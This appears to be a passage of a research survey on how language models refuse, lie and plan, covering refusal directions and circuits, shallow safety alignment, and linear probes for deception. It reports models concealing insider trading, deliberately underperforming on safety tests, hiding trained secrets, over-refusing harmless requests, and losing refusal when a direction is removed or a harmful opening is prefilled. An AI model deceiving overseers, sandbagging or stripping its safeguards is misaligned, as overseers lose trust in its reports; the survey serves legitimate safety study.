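A model trained only on refusals may refuse nearly everything, so the last column is more informative. In that column, ordinary helpful examples made up the rest of the weight, and refusal fell as the request moved away from the training text. These requests are harmless and mildly worded, so a model that refused only in response to alarming words would answer them. Ordinary words can therefore cause a refusal too, and "filing cabinet" may be enough if it appeared beside a burglary in training. However, the paraphrases change the topic as well as the words, so the model may have learned to refuse questions about office documents in general.

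Triggers can't explain all of the over-refusal in these experiments. When the helpful examples came from a general set of about 22,000 instructions, the trained model refused 96% of a set of school mathematics problems, which have little in common with harmful requests. It may have learned to refuse anything that looked unlike its helpful examples. Xue and colleagues reduced refusal of the mathematics problems to 1% with only 248 helpful examples built from the triggers. On one safety test, the share of harmful requests that the model failed to refuse rose from about 1% to 8%, compared with 86% before any safety training. The model still refused 59% of a set of harmless requests written to sound harmful.

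Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, measured how single words affect refusal in eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters. Their experiments bear on both cells of the table where the two rules disagree. In harmless requests that most of the models refused, they swapped the word most associated with refusal for a milder synonym, which lowered refusal by 5 to 29 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing a neutral word lowered it by only 1 to 5 points. In harmful requests, milder wording lowered refusal by 8 to 23 points.

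The effects are similar in size, which suggests that wording contributes to refusal whether or not the request is harmful. They are also too small for wording alone to determine refusal, since changing one word usually left much of the refusal in place. We would expect this pattern from a model that adds together the contributions of wording and harmfulness.

The result for harmful requests is harder to interpret. The word most associated with refusal is usually the one that names the harm, so replacing it with a milder synonym may also make the request less explicit. Only AI systems checked that the meaning had stayed the same. The harmfulness of the replies rose by at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, so many of the replies that replaced refusals may have done little harm. For a quarter of the requests, the researchers could find no synonym without a harmful association, so changing the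 wording would change the request.

### A lexicon of 71,583 words

To rank words, Zhang and colleagues first needed a direction that reflects wording and not the request as a whole. They appended pairs of words, such as "bomb" and "garden", to the same 96 prompts. For prompt p and word pair w, they split the difference in activity between the two versions into four parts:

D(p, w) = μ + A(p) + B(w) + I(p, w)

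Here μ is the shift that all the prompts and words share, A depends on the prompt, B depends on the word, and I is what remains for each combination of prompt and word. In Qwen3.5-4B, μ accounted for 30% of the squared size of the differences and B for only 15%. Most of the alarming words therefore shift the model's activity in much the same way. Adding μ alone increased refusal in all eight models.

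The researchers then appended each of 71,583 words to 48 harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B wrongly refuses, and measured how far each word moved the activity along μ. Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crimes ranked at the end that favours refusal, and words for a style of writing, such as "whimsical", ranked at the opposite end. The ranking also predicted behaviour on new prompts, where words from the bottom 1% lowered refusal by about 17 points and words from the top 1% raised it by 37. Across 40 test words, the rank correlation between a word's position in the ranking and its effect on refusal was 0.92. In the other seven models, each with its own ranking, the correlation ranged from 0.54 to 0.96.

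The order of words in this lexicon depends on the prompts used to build it. When the researchers rebuilt it from plainly harmless prompts, the new order had a correlation of only 0.32 with the old one, and "bomb" fell from the 97th percentile to the 70th. A word's effect depends on the text around it, so these rules are less crude than "refuse if the prompt contains this word".

Some of the refusals may occur because the added word changes the prompt's meaning. When the ten words that pushed hardest towards refusal made the model refuse harmless prompts, it nearly always treated the added word as part of the request. In another experiment, however, researchers inserted a stray word into harmful prompts and asked Qwen3.5-4B, in a separate chat, which word had been added by accident. The model reliably named it in about 44% of cases, mostly when the word was at the end. In those cases, the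 stray word still raised refusal by 19 to 33 points, depending on its position, even though the model could identify it as out of place.

Zhang and colleagues tested only English prompts and did not check whether safety training creates the lexicon. It plausibly does, because in the experiments with refusal triggers, ordinary phrases acquired the same effect during training.

### A small circuit that refuses

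Circuits found using one dataset of harmful requests also produce refusals on requests from another, which is evidence for a general mechanism. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for these circuits in three models that had been through pretraining but not safety training, and that already refused some harmful requests. They searched for a small set of MLP neurons that would make the model refuse even without the other MLP neurons, and without which the model would comply.

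| Model | Full model refuses | Circuit alone refuses | Share of neurons in circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 48% | 100% | 0.74% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 35% | 100% | 0.80% |
| Mistral-7B | 16% | 100% | 0.75% |

The models refused none of these requests when the circuit was switched off. Switching off a random set of the same number of neurons had much less effect on another safety test, so the circuit has a special role in refusal.

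Whether the circuit detects harm is less clear. A circuit that refused every request, even harmless ones, would also score 100% here. The search rewarded the circuit for producing refusals and the remaining neurons for complying with harmful requests, but it did not reward the circuit for answering harmless ones. The circuit also refuses far more than the full model does, so it doesn't reproduce how the model normally decides. The search covered only MLP neurons, so the circuit could still use all of the attention heads.

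The circuit isn't unique either. Independent searches on the same model found circuits that overlapped by only 26% on average. Méloux and colleagues demonstrated the same problem in tiny networks. Yu and colleagues followed one circuit through the early stages of safety training and found that its overlap from one stage to the next fell from 98% to 78%.

Training provides better evidence that these neurons can support a harm rule. When the researchers confined safety training to the circuit, the models refused 58% fewer harmless requests on average than after ordinary safety training, and their harmfulness score was 63% lower. Neurons that could only refuse everything would not improve both measures at once. However, these results show what the neurons can learn to do, not what they did before the extra training.

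### The same request in different languages

Translation changes every word of a request but not its harm, so it is a stronger test of whether refusal depends on particular words than replacing a single word. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless requests into 13 languages. Refusal directions taken from English, German, Chinese and Thai were roughly parallel. Removing any one of them largely eliminated refusal in all the languages where the models normally refuse. These models therefore don't need a separate refusal mechanism for each language.

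Language models refuse harmful requests much more reliably in some languages than in others. Gemma 2 9B complied with 0.4% of harmful requests in English, 7.9% in Korean and 56.6% in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' internal activity, which separates harmful from harmless requests less clearly outside English.

*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) extended the test to three languages with less training text. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B. A separation score of 1 means that harmful and harmless requests form two perfectly distinct groups, and a score near 0 means that the groups overlap.

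| Language | Complies with harmful requests | Complies after adding the English refusal direction | Separation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | – | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 1% | 0.169 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 41% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 43% | 0.065 |

The refusal direction taken from English restores nearly all refusal in Belarusian but only about half in Bashkir and Tajik. Directions taken from Bashkir and Tajik had little reliable effect in any language, including their own. This is expected because the model almost never refuses in those two languages, which leaves little refusal activity to measure. Ivanova concludes that languages share the refusal direction to different degrees.

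Low separation could mean that the model fails to detect harm in these languages, or that it detects the harm and doesn't act on it. Both studies measured separation at the template tokens, where Zhao and colleagues found that activity reflects what the model is about to do. A model that detected the harm but was about to comply could therefore show low separation there. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) found that activity in three other small models still showed whether a request was harmful in many languages where refusal was unreliable, though not in some of the languages with the least training text.

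### From shared detection to uneven refusal

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) traces the gap between detection and refusal in Sarvam-30B, a model built for English and the major Indian languages. The paper compares English with Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. The model is a 19-layer mixture of experts. Most layers contain 128 small MLPs, called experts, and send each token to only six of them.

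The middle layers remove much of the difference between languages. A probe could identify the language of a request 99.6% of the time early in the network, 40% of the time by layer 11 (guessing would give 17%), and 96% of the time at the last layer. The middle layers are also where a request's harmfulness becomes detectable, and the directions that represent it are nearly the same in every language, with a cosine similarity of 0.95 between Indian languages and 0.90 between English and the Indian languages. But the difference between harmful and harmless requests was larger in English, with a size of 37 compared with 22 to 25 in the other languages.

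The refusal signal forms later than the harm signal and in a different direction. Kompella and Mahajan compared the model's activity when it refused with its activity when it complied. The difference was almost perpendicular to the harm direction in every layer, and its size grew from 14 at layer 11 to 82 at the last layer. So the later layers have to convert the harm signal into a refusal signal. A model can detect harm correctly and still fail at this step, much as Llama-3.1-8B can add 8 and 6 correctly and then name the wrong month.

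Different parts of the model appear to turn recognized harm into a refusal in different languages. For each language and layer, the researchers listed the ten experts whose use was most closely related to harm. English shared five to seven of its ten with each Indian language at layer 11, but at most two at the last layer. If training strengthens the late experts that produce refusals in English, it may do little to strengthen those that produce them in Tamil. The researchers present this only as a possible explanation, because they measured which experts were active and did not swap them between languages.

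Interventions support the broader account. Researchers took harmful requests that the model had answered and strengthened the harm signal at layer 10 for every token the model generated. The model refused 65% of them, but only 4% of harmless requests. A random change of the same strength led to refusals in about 13% of cases. When the researchers strengthened the signal in only one pass through the network, the effect faded within about two layers and never reached the output. In this model, refusal seems to build up as the model writes its reply.

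The paper also reports that attention in the last layer works against refusal. Halving its output restored refusal on 54% of the harmful requests that the model had answered, with little effect on harmless ones and a 9% rise in perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text). Doubling the output of the experts that promote refusal had a similar effect, but it more than doubled perplexity and damaged the replies. In this model, the later layers can already produce refusals in the Indian languages, but attention in the last layer suppresses them.

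Sarvam-30B writes out its reasoning before it replies, almost entirely in English script even when the request is in another language, so some of the shared detection may come from the model working partly in English. Kompella and Mahajan repeated part of the analysis on Qwen3-30B-A3B, which answered without written reasoning. It complied with 28% of harmful requests in the Indian languages and 7% in English, and its harm-related experts also overlapped most in the middle layers and hardly at all in the final ones. They did not test whether refusal builds up over Qwen's reply. Sarvam was also built for the languages in which it showed shared detection, so a model may not show it in a language it has rarely seen.

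### The first few tokens of a reply

A model can be right about which requests to refuse and still have a narrow rule for how to refuse them. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that safety training mostly changes how a reply begins. On a set of harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96% of the time. When models with no safety training were made to start their replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful replies fell from 69% to 2% for Llama-2-7B and from 85% to 1% for Gemma-7B. These models had already learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues, so safety training only needed to teach them how to start one.

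To see whether training had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared each chat model with its untrained version at every token of a harmful answer. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p(v) · log( p(v) / q(v) )

where p(v) is the probability that the chat model gives to the next token v, q(v) is the untrained model's probability, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. D is 0 when the models make identical predictions. It was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. The consequence is that refusal depends heavily on how the reply starts. Once a reply already contained the beginning of a harmful answer, the chat models' rate of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50%.

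Qi and colleagues suggest that training rarely shows a model how to recover after it has started a harmful answer. People who write example refusals don't begin with harmful advice and then switch to refusing. In reinforcement learning, a model that opens with refusals almost never starts a harmful answer, so it gets almost no practice in stopping one.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add that training changes early tokens more than later ones because the training signal is larger there. If a model gives the correct next token a probability p, the standard loss pushes that token's logit up with a strength of 1 − p. If the first word of a refusal has a p of 0.1, the push is 0.9. If the words after "I cannot help with" have a p of 0.99, the push is only 0.01. Lyu and colleagues prove a general version of this for models that are nearly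 certain of later tokens. In the two Llama models they measured, however, the probability rose sharply after the first few tokens but levelled off at around 0.5, which would still leave a push of about 0.5. The argument therefore explains why early tokens change more, but not why later ones change so little. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) proposes that the training signal is also diluted at later tokens because they depend on longer stretches of text.

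Newer methods have spread the effects of safety training beyond the first few tokens of a reply. Qi and colleagues made models more robust by training them on examples that begin with a harmful answer and then turn to a refusal. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly overall as a standard method did. At tokens 20 to 100, average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model learns to assess a conversation before it replies, and training changes it most around the point where it commits to a decision. The concentration on the first few tokens therefore comes from particular training methods and is not a fixed limit of language models.

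*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that researchers can still detect the harm signal far into a harmful reply if they insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. Detected this way, the signal becomes clearer as the harmful text accumulates. The signal is much weaker at the tokens of the reply itself. The model has information that could stop the reply, but ordinary generation makes little use of it.

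Training a model to refuse even after it has begun to agree does not fix its rule for when to refuse. Xue and colleagues also trained Llama 2 on the kind of examples that Qi and colleagues recommend, in which the refusal follows an opening that agrees to help. Even with most of the weight on helpful examples, the model then refused 67% of harmless trigger requests, up from 22%.

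## Whether lying has one internal signature

Lies are harder to recognise than refusals because a lie can read exactly like an honest answer. If a model's internal activity changed in the same way whenever it lied, a single probe could catch lies that nobody could spot in the text. Whether such a signature exists depends partly on what counts as a lie.

Suppose a model tells a customer that a used car has never been in an accident, when in fact it has. If the model misread the car's records, it doesn't represent the statement as false. If the customer asked for a story about a dishonest salesman, the model may represent the salesman's words as false without trying to mislead anyone. The statement is deceptive only if the model has read the records correctly and makes the statement so that the customer will believe it. The model could also deceive the customer without a false statement, by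 praising the new tyres and leaving out the accident.

A detector built for one of these cases may fail on the others. One that reads the model's internal activity can't flag the misread records, because nothing inside the model marks the mistake. One that responds to every statement the model represents as false will flag the story and miss the remark about the tyres. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, use "strategic deception" only for systematic attempts to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. Many benchmarks target the broader category of lying, which means asserting something the model believes is false.

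### The search for a truth direction

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained classifiers, an early kind of probe, to tell true statements from false ones using a model's internal activity as it processed them. Marks and Tegmark (2023) reported that a single direction in that activity could separate the two. Levinstein and Herrmann then found, in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), that such probes fail on negated sentences. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), the probes misclassified even the negations of statements from their own training data. A probe might get "Paris is the capital of France" right and "Paris is not the capital of France" wrong, for instance because it had learned which words usually go together.

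Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler replied in *Truth Is Universal* (2024) that truth takes up two dimensions. One direction separates true from false in every sentence, and the other reverses when the sentence is negated. In simplified form, the part of the activity that reflects truth is

t · G + t · n · P

where t is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, n is 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one, and G and P are perpendicular directions. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences always sees n = 1, so it learns G + P. A true negated sentence lies at G − P, and the probe gives it the score

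(G + P) · (G − P) = |G|² − |P|²

If P is longer than G, the score is negative and the probe classifies the true sentence as false. But G alone would have classified every sentence correctly, and a probe trained on both kinds of sentence could have found it.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) reports that truth directions also change from layer to layer, emerge in earlier layers for factual tasks than for reasoning tasks, and depend on the instructions in the prompt.

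*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) compared five kinds of truth, mainly in Llama-3.3-70B: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction and ethical judgements. Probes trained on any one of these worked well on the others but failed on two kinds of lie. In sycophantic lies, the model drops its original answer to a science or mathematics question to agree with a user who claims expertise. In expectation-inverted lies, the prompt asks the model to play a dishonest person, so a true statement breaks the agreement and counts as a lie.

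The probes scored an AUROC of about 0.55 on these lies. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random lie above a random honest statement, so guessing scores 0.5. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements. A score that far below 0.5 suggests that the probe had learned literal truth with the labels reversed.

Some of the gap between kinds of dishonesty seems to come from the training that turns a model into an assistant. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, probes for other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the version without that training and 0.62 in the chat version.

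### What each answer predicts

If deception is one general procedure that leaves the same internal trace each time, a probe trained on lies about share trading should also detect lies about laboratory results. Strengthening the trace found in one setting should also make the model lie in another.

Lying may instead be a set of local habits. A model might deny knowing hazardous facts because its training rewarded refusals, and agree with experts because its training rewarded agreement. A probe for the false denials would then miss the insincere agreement. Neither habit would give the model a way to hide an illegal trade, although narrow training sometimes makes a model dishonest more broadly.

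The worst case for a monitor is a general ability to deceive that leaves no common trace. Smith and colleagues illustrate this with a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. The program may have no component for discovered attacks, because its search for good moves produces each one. A model that planned well enough might likewise deceive whenever deception served its goal, without any feature for deception. Smith and colleagues don't find this exact mechanism very plausible for language models, but the example shows that a general behaviour need not have a single internal signature.

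### Probes for strategic deception

*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a probe can detect the intention to deceive rather than falsehood. Natarajan and colleagues describe the training data as simple facts paired with an instruction to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person. The model's words, such as "The blue whale is the", are the same under both instructions. The researchers left out the last five tokens of each fact so the probe could not learn from whether the statement was true. They tested the probe on replies in which a model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety test, and reported AUROCs above 0.96.

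A monitor needs a threshold for raising an alarm, so a high AUROC alone doesn't make a probe usable. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set their threshold to flag 1% of answers to ordinary instructions, and reported catching at least 96% of lies. Even at those rates, if one reply in a thousand were a lie, the monitor would raise about ten false alarms for each lie it caught.

The reported rate also appears to be too high. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce it only by copying an apparent error in the released code, which set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens instead of whole replies. When they corrected the error, the share of lies caught in a role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

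The probe also raises false alarms. Natarajan and colleagues found that it flagged many harmless pieces of fiction as deceptive. In one example, Gemma 2 9B plays a Boeing spokesperson and answers truthfully when a customer asks whether the company knew about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The probe flagged this answer, but a probe trained with prompts about overt lies did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the original probe may classify the truth as deceptive when the model's role calls for a lie.

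### From one kind of lie to another

To see whether different lies need different probes, Natarajan and colleagues wrote training prompts for 16 kinds of deception, including bluffing, evasion and concealment. They tested the resulting probes on ten datasets of replies from Gemma 2 9B.

| Probe | Average of ten datasets | Lies under pressure about known facts | Deliberate underperformance | Explicit instruction to lie |
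|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 0.689 | 0.374 | 0.518 | 0.984 |
| Best specialised probe for each dataset | 0.797 | 0.697 | 0.657 | 0.985 |

The best single probe for all ten datasets averaged only 0.721. This is weaker evidence for local habits than it seems, because choosing the best of many probes after seeing their scores inflates the specialised probes' results. When the researchers chose the best probe on half of a dataset and tested it on the other half, it came first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. The specialised probes for white lies, forgery, evasion and three other kinds of deception also gave similar scores to the same replies, which separate habits would not explain.

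Deception that a prompt orders may differ from deception that a model engages in without being told to. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared the two in Llama-3.1-70B, using scenarios that either told the model to deceive or only gave it a reason to. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of a probe's accuracies on deceptive and on honest replies.

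| Training data | Tested on instructed deception | Tested on spontaneous deception |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed | 100% | 89% |
| Spontaneous | 98% | 93% |

Probes therefore transferred well in both directions, though training on spontaneous deception worked better. Distinguishing kinds of deception was much harder. A probe trained on instructed examples to distinguish fabrication from omission correctly identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications.

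Luikham's interventions are better evidence of a shared mechanism, because they change what the model does. Adding the direction for instructed fabrication raised the average fabrication score on spontaneous prompts from 6 to 85 out of 100. Subtracting it turned 97% of spontaneous fabrications into replies that a judge model rated honest, while subtracting random directions did so for 35%. There were few fabrications, and another model wrote the scenarios for this one test. Still, a direction involved only in following instructions should not have had this effect.

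Lie-detection probes transfer best when only the language changes. *Rift* (2026) reports that probes trained on English lies scored 1.0 on lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German, even when the prompts had the same length. When the format changed between role-play and a bluffing game, in either direction, probes averaged 0.873 within the same model family. The models had at most 3.8 billion parameters and lied only when instructed to, so these results provide little evidence about a large model that hides something on its own.

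### When a lie and an honest answer use the same words

Liars' Bench (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of lies, with 72,863 lies and honest replies from four open models in seven datasets. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes trained on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions do little better than chance on most of the datasets, at a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary answers.

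Al Zami and colleagues measured transfer between six sets of lies in Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on a single set averaged 0.983 on that set and 0.732 on the other five. To find a direction without labelled lies, they also had the model play deceptive and honest characters and subtracted the average activity for the honest ones from the average for the deceptive ones, much as Arditi and colleagues extracted a refusal direction. This persona direction averaged 0.916. It also beat the single-set probes in Mistral and Gemma models, but in Qwen2.5-72B it scored 0.453 and the probes scored 0.559.

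The hardest dataset in the benchmark contains hazardous questions that the model can answer, though it sometimes says it doesn't know the answer. Of Llama's 139 lies, 125 are denials of this kind. A rule that flags every denial would therefore score 0.916 without using the model's internals.

To remove this cue, Al Zami and colleagues kept only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer," which left 78 lies and 112 honest replies. The persona direction scored 0.721 on them, no better than the best random directions, which reached 0.733. On these lies, the direction mostly responds to the wording of a denial.

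A different direction did better. The researchers wrote the same denial after 60 general questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, then took the difference in activity between the two sets. On the identical replies, this "knowledge direction" scored 0.793 in Llama and 0.840 in Mistral, both above the random range. Its score was just above that range in Qwen and within it in Gemma, where there were only 34 lies to test.

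So at least two models carry a signal that distinguishes a false denial from a true one. But the signal may reflect whether the model knows the answer, which it needs to know whether it hides a fact or states it. The questions behind the lies also differ from those behind the honest denials, so the signal could partly reflect their topics. None of these detectors is ready for use as an alarm. When Al Zami and colleagues set thresholds that flag 1% of the honest answers in each dataset, no detector caught more than 47% of the lies on any model.

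### Lies that come from training

Prompted lies may be easy to detect because the instruction to lie is still in the model's context. Cooney and colleagues compared prompted lies with lies produced by fine-tuning. They trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender or a habit of deliberately failing at mathematics. The table shows median balanced accuracy for three detectors.

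| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe of the kind that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe read while the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier based on yes-or-no answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The first of these probes still had an AUROC of 0.75 on trained lies, down from 0.91, so part of its collapse came from a threshold that no longer fit. Fine-tuning doesn't explain the rest, because the probe was also at chance on an ordinary Qwen model prompted to hide the user's gender. This suggests that the probe is bad at detecting this kind of secret, whether the model was trained or prompted to keep it. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the same prompted model, so fine-tuning probably did cause its drop.

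All of these detectors tended to be better at detecting prompted lies in more capable models, across 31 models with up to a trillion parameters. That trend may not hold for trained lies, which Cooney and colleagues tested in only two closely related models.

### The shortage of clear examples

Smith and colleagues raise a more basic objection. They argue that researchers don't have enough examples that can be confidently labeled as deceptive, which are needed to test a detector of strategic deception.

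A learned reflex can look like deliberate deception. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may be trying to make its owner think it needs the toilet, or may have learned only that whining opens the door. We could find out by watching what it does when the owner is obviously sceptical. Similarly, a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. The difference is between a heuristic and a general algorithm, and a benchmark that mixes the two kinds of behaviour can't show which one a probe detects.

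Role-play causes another difficulty, because a model that writes a character's lies as fiction is not lying to the reader. The MASK benchmark, which tests honesty under pressure, includes a scenario in which the model is a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it also described its own ramrod posture, as if writing a scene. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would be most likely to write prompts like those in MASK, it often suggested an AI safety researcher.

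A prompt can also change what a model believes. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, Smith and colleagues found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise, but it nearly always dropped its MASK roles when they told it to stop role-playing. If Gemini now represents itself as Qwen, it is mistaken rather than lying, and a lie detector should not flag its claim.

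Researchers could avoid having to establish a motive by aiming to detect lies instead of strategic deception, but they would still have to establish what the model believes. They could also study agents that carry out realistic tasks, since an agent's actions can contradict its claims. Smith and colleagues are optimistic about this approach, although such behaviour often has simpler explanations too.

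Cooney and colleagues offer the most developed reply. They kept only lies where the model's written reasoning revealed the hidden belief. One model, for example, reasoned that it knew the user was female and should deny it. They then checked that the belief affected tasks outside the training data. When the user asked for a French translation of a sentence about going to the bakery, the model chose the feminine "allée". The versions based on the newer Qwen model acted on the trained gender in 78% of such tests. This is strong evidence of a real belief, because a reflex to deny knowledge would not produce feminine verb endings.

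But the method selects lies that someone can detect by reading the model's reasoning, so the test set would exclude a model that deceived without writing down its plan. This selection helps explain why a judge model that read the reasoning did best on the trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is circular, because researchers can prove that a model is lying only if they have already detected the lie in some other way.

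Detectors built on simple lies may still work on strategic deception. Smith and colleagues accept this but argue that nobody can currently confirm it. Their objection matters less for comparisons between known kinds of lie, as long as the labels are right, but sometimes they are wrong. When Cooney and colleagues had a model check the answers in one Liars' Bench dataset, it disagreed with 34% of the labels on supposed lies and 13% of those on honest replies. Errors on that scale would lower the score of even a perfect detector.

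### Why poor transfer leaves the question open

A probe can fail on new lies even if the model has a general signal for lying. In the negation example, the model had the general direction G, but the probe was trained on affirmative sentences, which don't distinguish G from P. A probe trained only on false denials of knowledge could likewise learn a mixture of "this is a lie" and "this is a denial".

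Ying and colleagues tested this by training a single probe on all their kinds of truth and lying together. It did about as well on each kind as the best probe trained on one kind alone, including the sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies that the other probes had failed on. A direction that works across all the kinds therefore exists, and the earlier probes failed because they hadn't learned it.

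Comparing the directions of two probes can mislead in the same way. The usual cosine similarity counts every dimension equally, although a model's activity hardly varies along most of them. Ying and colleagues weighted the comparison by how the activity varies:

similarity(u, v) = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv)

Here u and v are the two probe directions and Σ is the covariance of the test data. This measure accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Two probes can therefore have a cosine near zero and still respond to much the same signal.

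The result also depends on which layer the probe reads. Al Zami and colleagues trained the same kind of probe at two layers of Llama and tested both on the false denials. The probe scored 0.109 at layer 20 and 0.936 at layer 40, but even the layer-40 probe flagged none of the lies at the benchmark's threshold. Someone who had looked only at layer 20, or only at how many lies were flagged, would have concluded that the model carried no usable signal.

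But a joint probe's success doesn't prove that there is one mechanism. If three habits each had their own direction, the sum of those directions could detect all three. A stricter test is to leave one kind of lie out of training and test the probe on it. When Al Zami and colleagues did this with their six sets, the probes averaged 0.850 on the held-out set, compared with 0.732 after training on a single set. Some of what the probes learned must be common to several kinds of lie.

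It is less clear that models use the common part. Ying and colleagues adjusted the activity of Llama-3.1-8B along different truth directions while it answered factual questions. Most of the directions specific to one kind of truth slightly strengthened its preference for the right answer, while the general direction slightly weakened it. They suggest that the general direction may be only a sum of the specific ones. If so, it would be information that can be read from the model but that the model doesn't use, like the information Dai and colleagues found in models predicting sequences. The effects were small, though, and the experiment tested factual accuracy rather than lying.

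A more direct experiment would derive a direction from several kinds of lie, suppress it, and test whether the model stops telling a kind of lie that wasn't used to derive it. Luikham's steering between instructed and spontaneous deception comes closest. It worked, but it covers only two settings in one model.

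## Planning in games, verse and long tasks

Whether models plan matters because a model that plans well enough could deceive people without any mechanism specific to deception. A model that compares the results of its options could also pursue its goal, whatever that goal is, in an unfamiliar situation, where a model that only reacts to familiar situations may do something irrelevant.

A model uses look-ahead if it represents steps that would follow from an action and uses them to decide what to do now. With a learned reaction, it goes straight from the situation to the action. For example, a chess player may attack two pieces at once with a knight because the pattern is familiar, or because they have worked out that the opponent can save only one. Both methods usually lead to the same move, but they lead to different moves when the opponent has a reply that saves both pieces.

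A probe that predicts a model's later moves is weak evidence of look-ahead, since moves made by habit can also follow a predictable sequence. Changing the model's representation of a later step and finding that its first step changes is stronger evidence. Search requires the model both to look ahead and to compare several possible futures.

### Othello: tracking the board

In Othello, each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. OthelloGPT, an eight-layer transformer, learned to predict the next move by training on 20 million games of random legal moves. Random players don't plan, so looking ahead would not have improved its predictions, but it had to work out the current board from the list of moves to predict which moves were legal.

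*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier evidence that OthelloGPT represents the state of the board. A linear probe applied at the end of the fourth layer classifies each square as empty, the current player's or the opponent's with over 99% accuracy. Editing the activity along the probe's directions changes the predicted moves. But a 2024 analysis traced this board representation to many local rules. One neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's if the opponent has just played A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. The rule is often right, but it doesn't check whose discs were on B4 and C4. The 2024 analysis's best guess was that the model uses a bag of heuristics, though it didn't rule out a compact algorithm alongside them.

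Singh and colleagues automated the search for such rules by fitting a small decision tree to each neuron. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons. The researchers then removed the neurons that respond to one line of discs that makes a move legal. For squares outside the middle of the board, this cut the move's probability by more than 90% in 34% of positions where that line made the move legal, compared with 8% where a different line did. The neurons therefore help the model predict moves that their line makes legal, but other mechanisms usually keep the probability from falling that far without them.

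A network that applied the exact rule for legal moves could have much the same neurons, so these don't show that it lacks a general rule. A move is legal if it traps discs along at least one line, and a network that checks every square at once needs a separate copy of that test for each square and line. The neuron for A4 is better evidence of a heuristic, because its rule can be wrong.

The network also doesn't behave like an exact algorithm. Cao, Hindupur and Ba found in *From States to Dynamics* (2026) that the probability it gives to illegal moves is low but rises during the game, reaching 7.1% by move 58. They also describe an earlier finding that a version trained on championship games could treat a move as legal after one opening but illegal after another that led to the same board. When researchers replaced even a few of that version's moves with other legal ones, most of its games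 became invalid. The version trained on random games was much more robust, probably because its training covered a wider range of positions.

### Chess: a move that depends on a later one

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a search through future moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. The network is a 15-layer transformer that chooses a move in a single pass. It has one position for each square of the board, so researchers can look for information about a future move on the square where the piece would land.

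The researchers used 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker network doesn't. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If Leela looks ahead, its activity at h4 should matter when it chooses the knight move. They made a small change to each board that altered Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then patched activity from the altered board into the original run, one square at a time.

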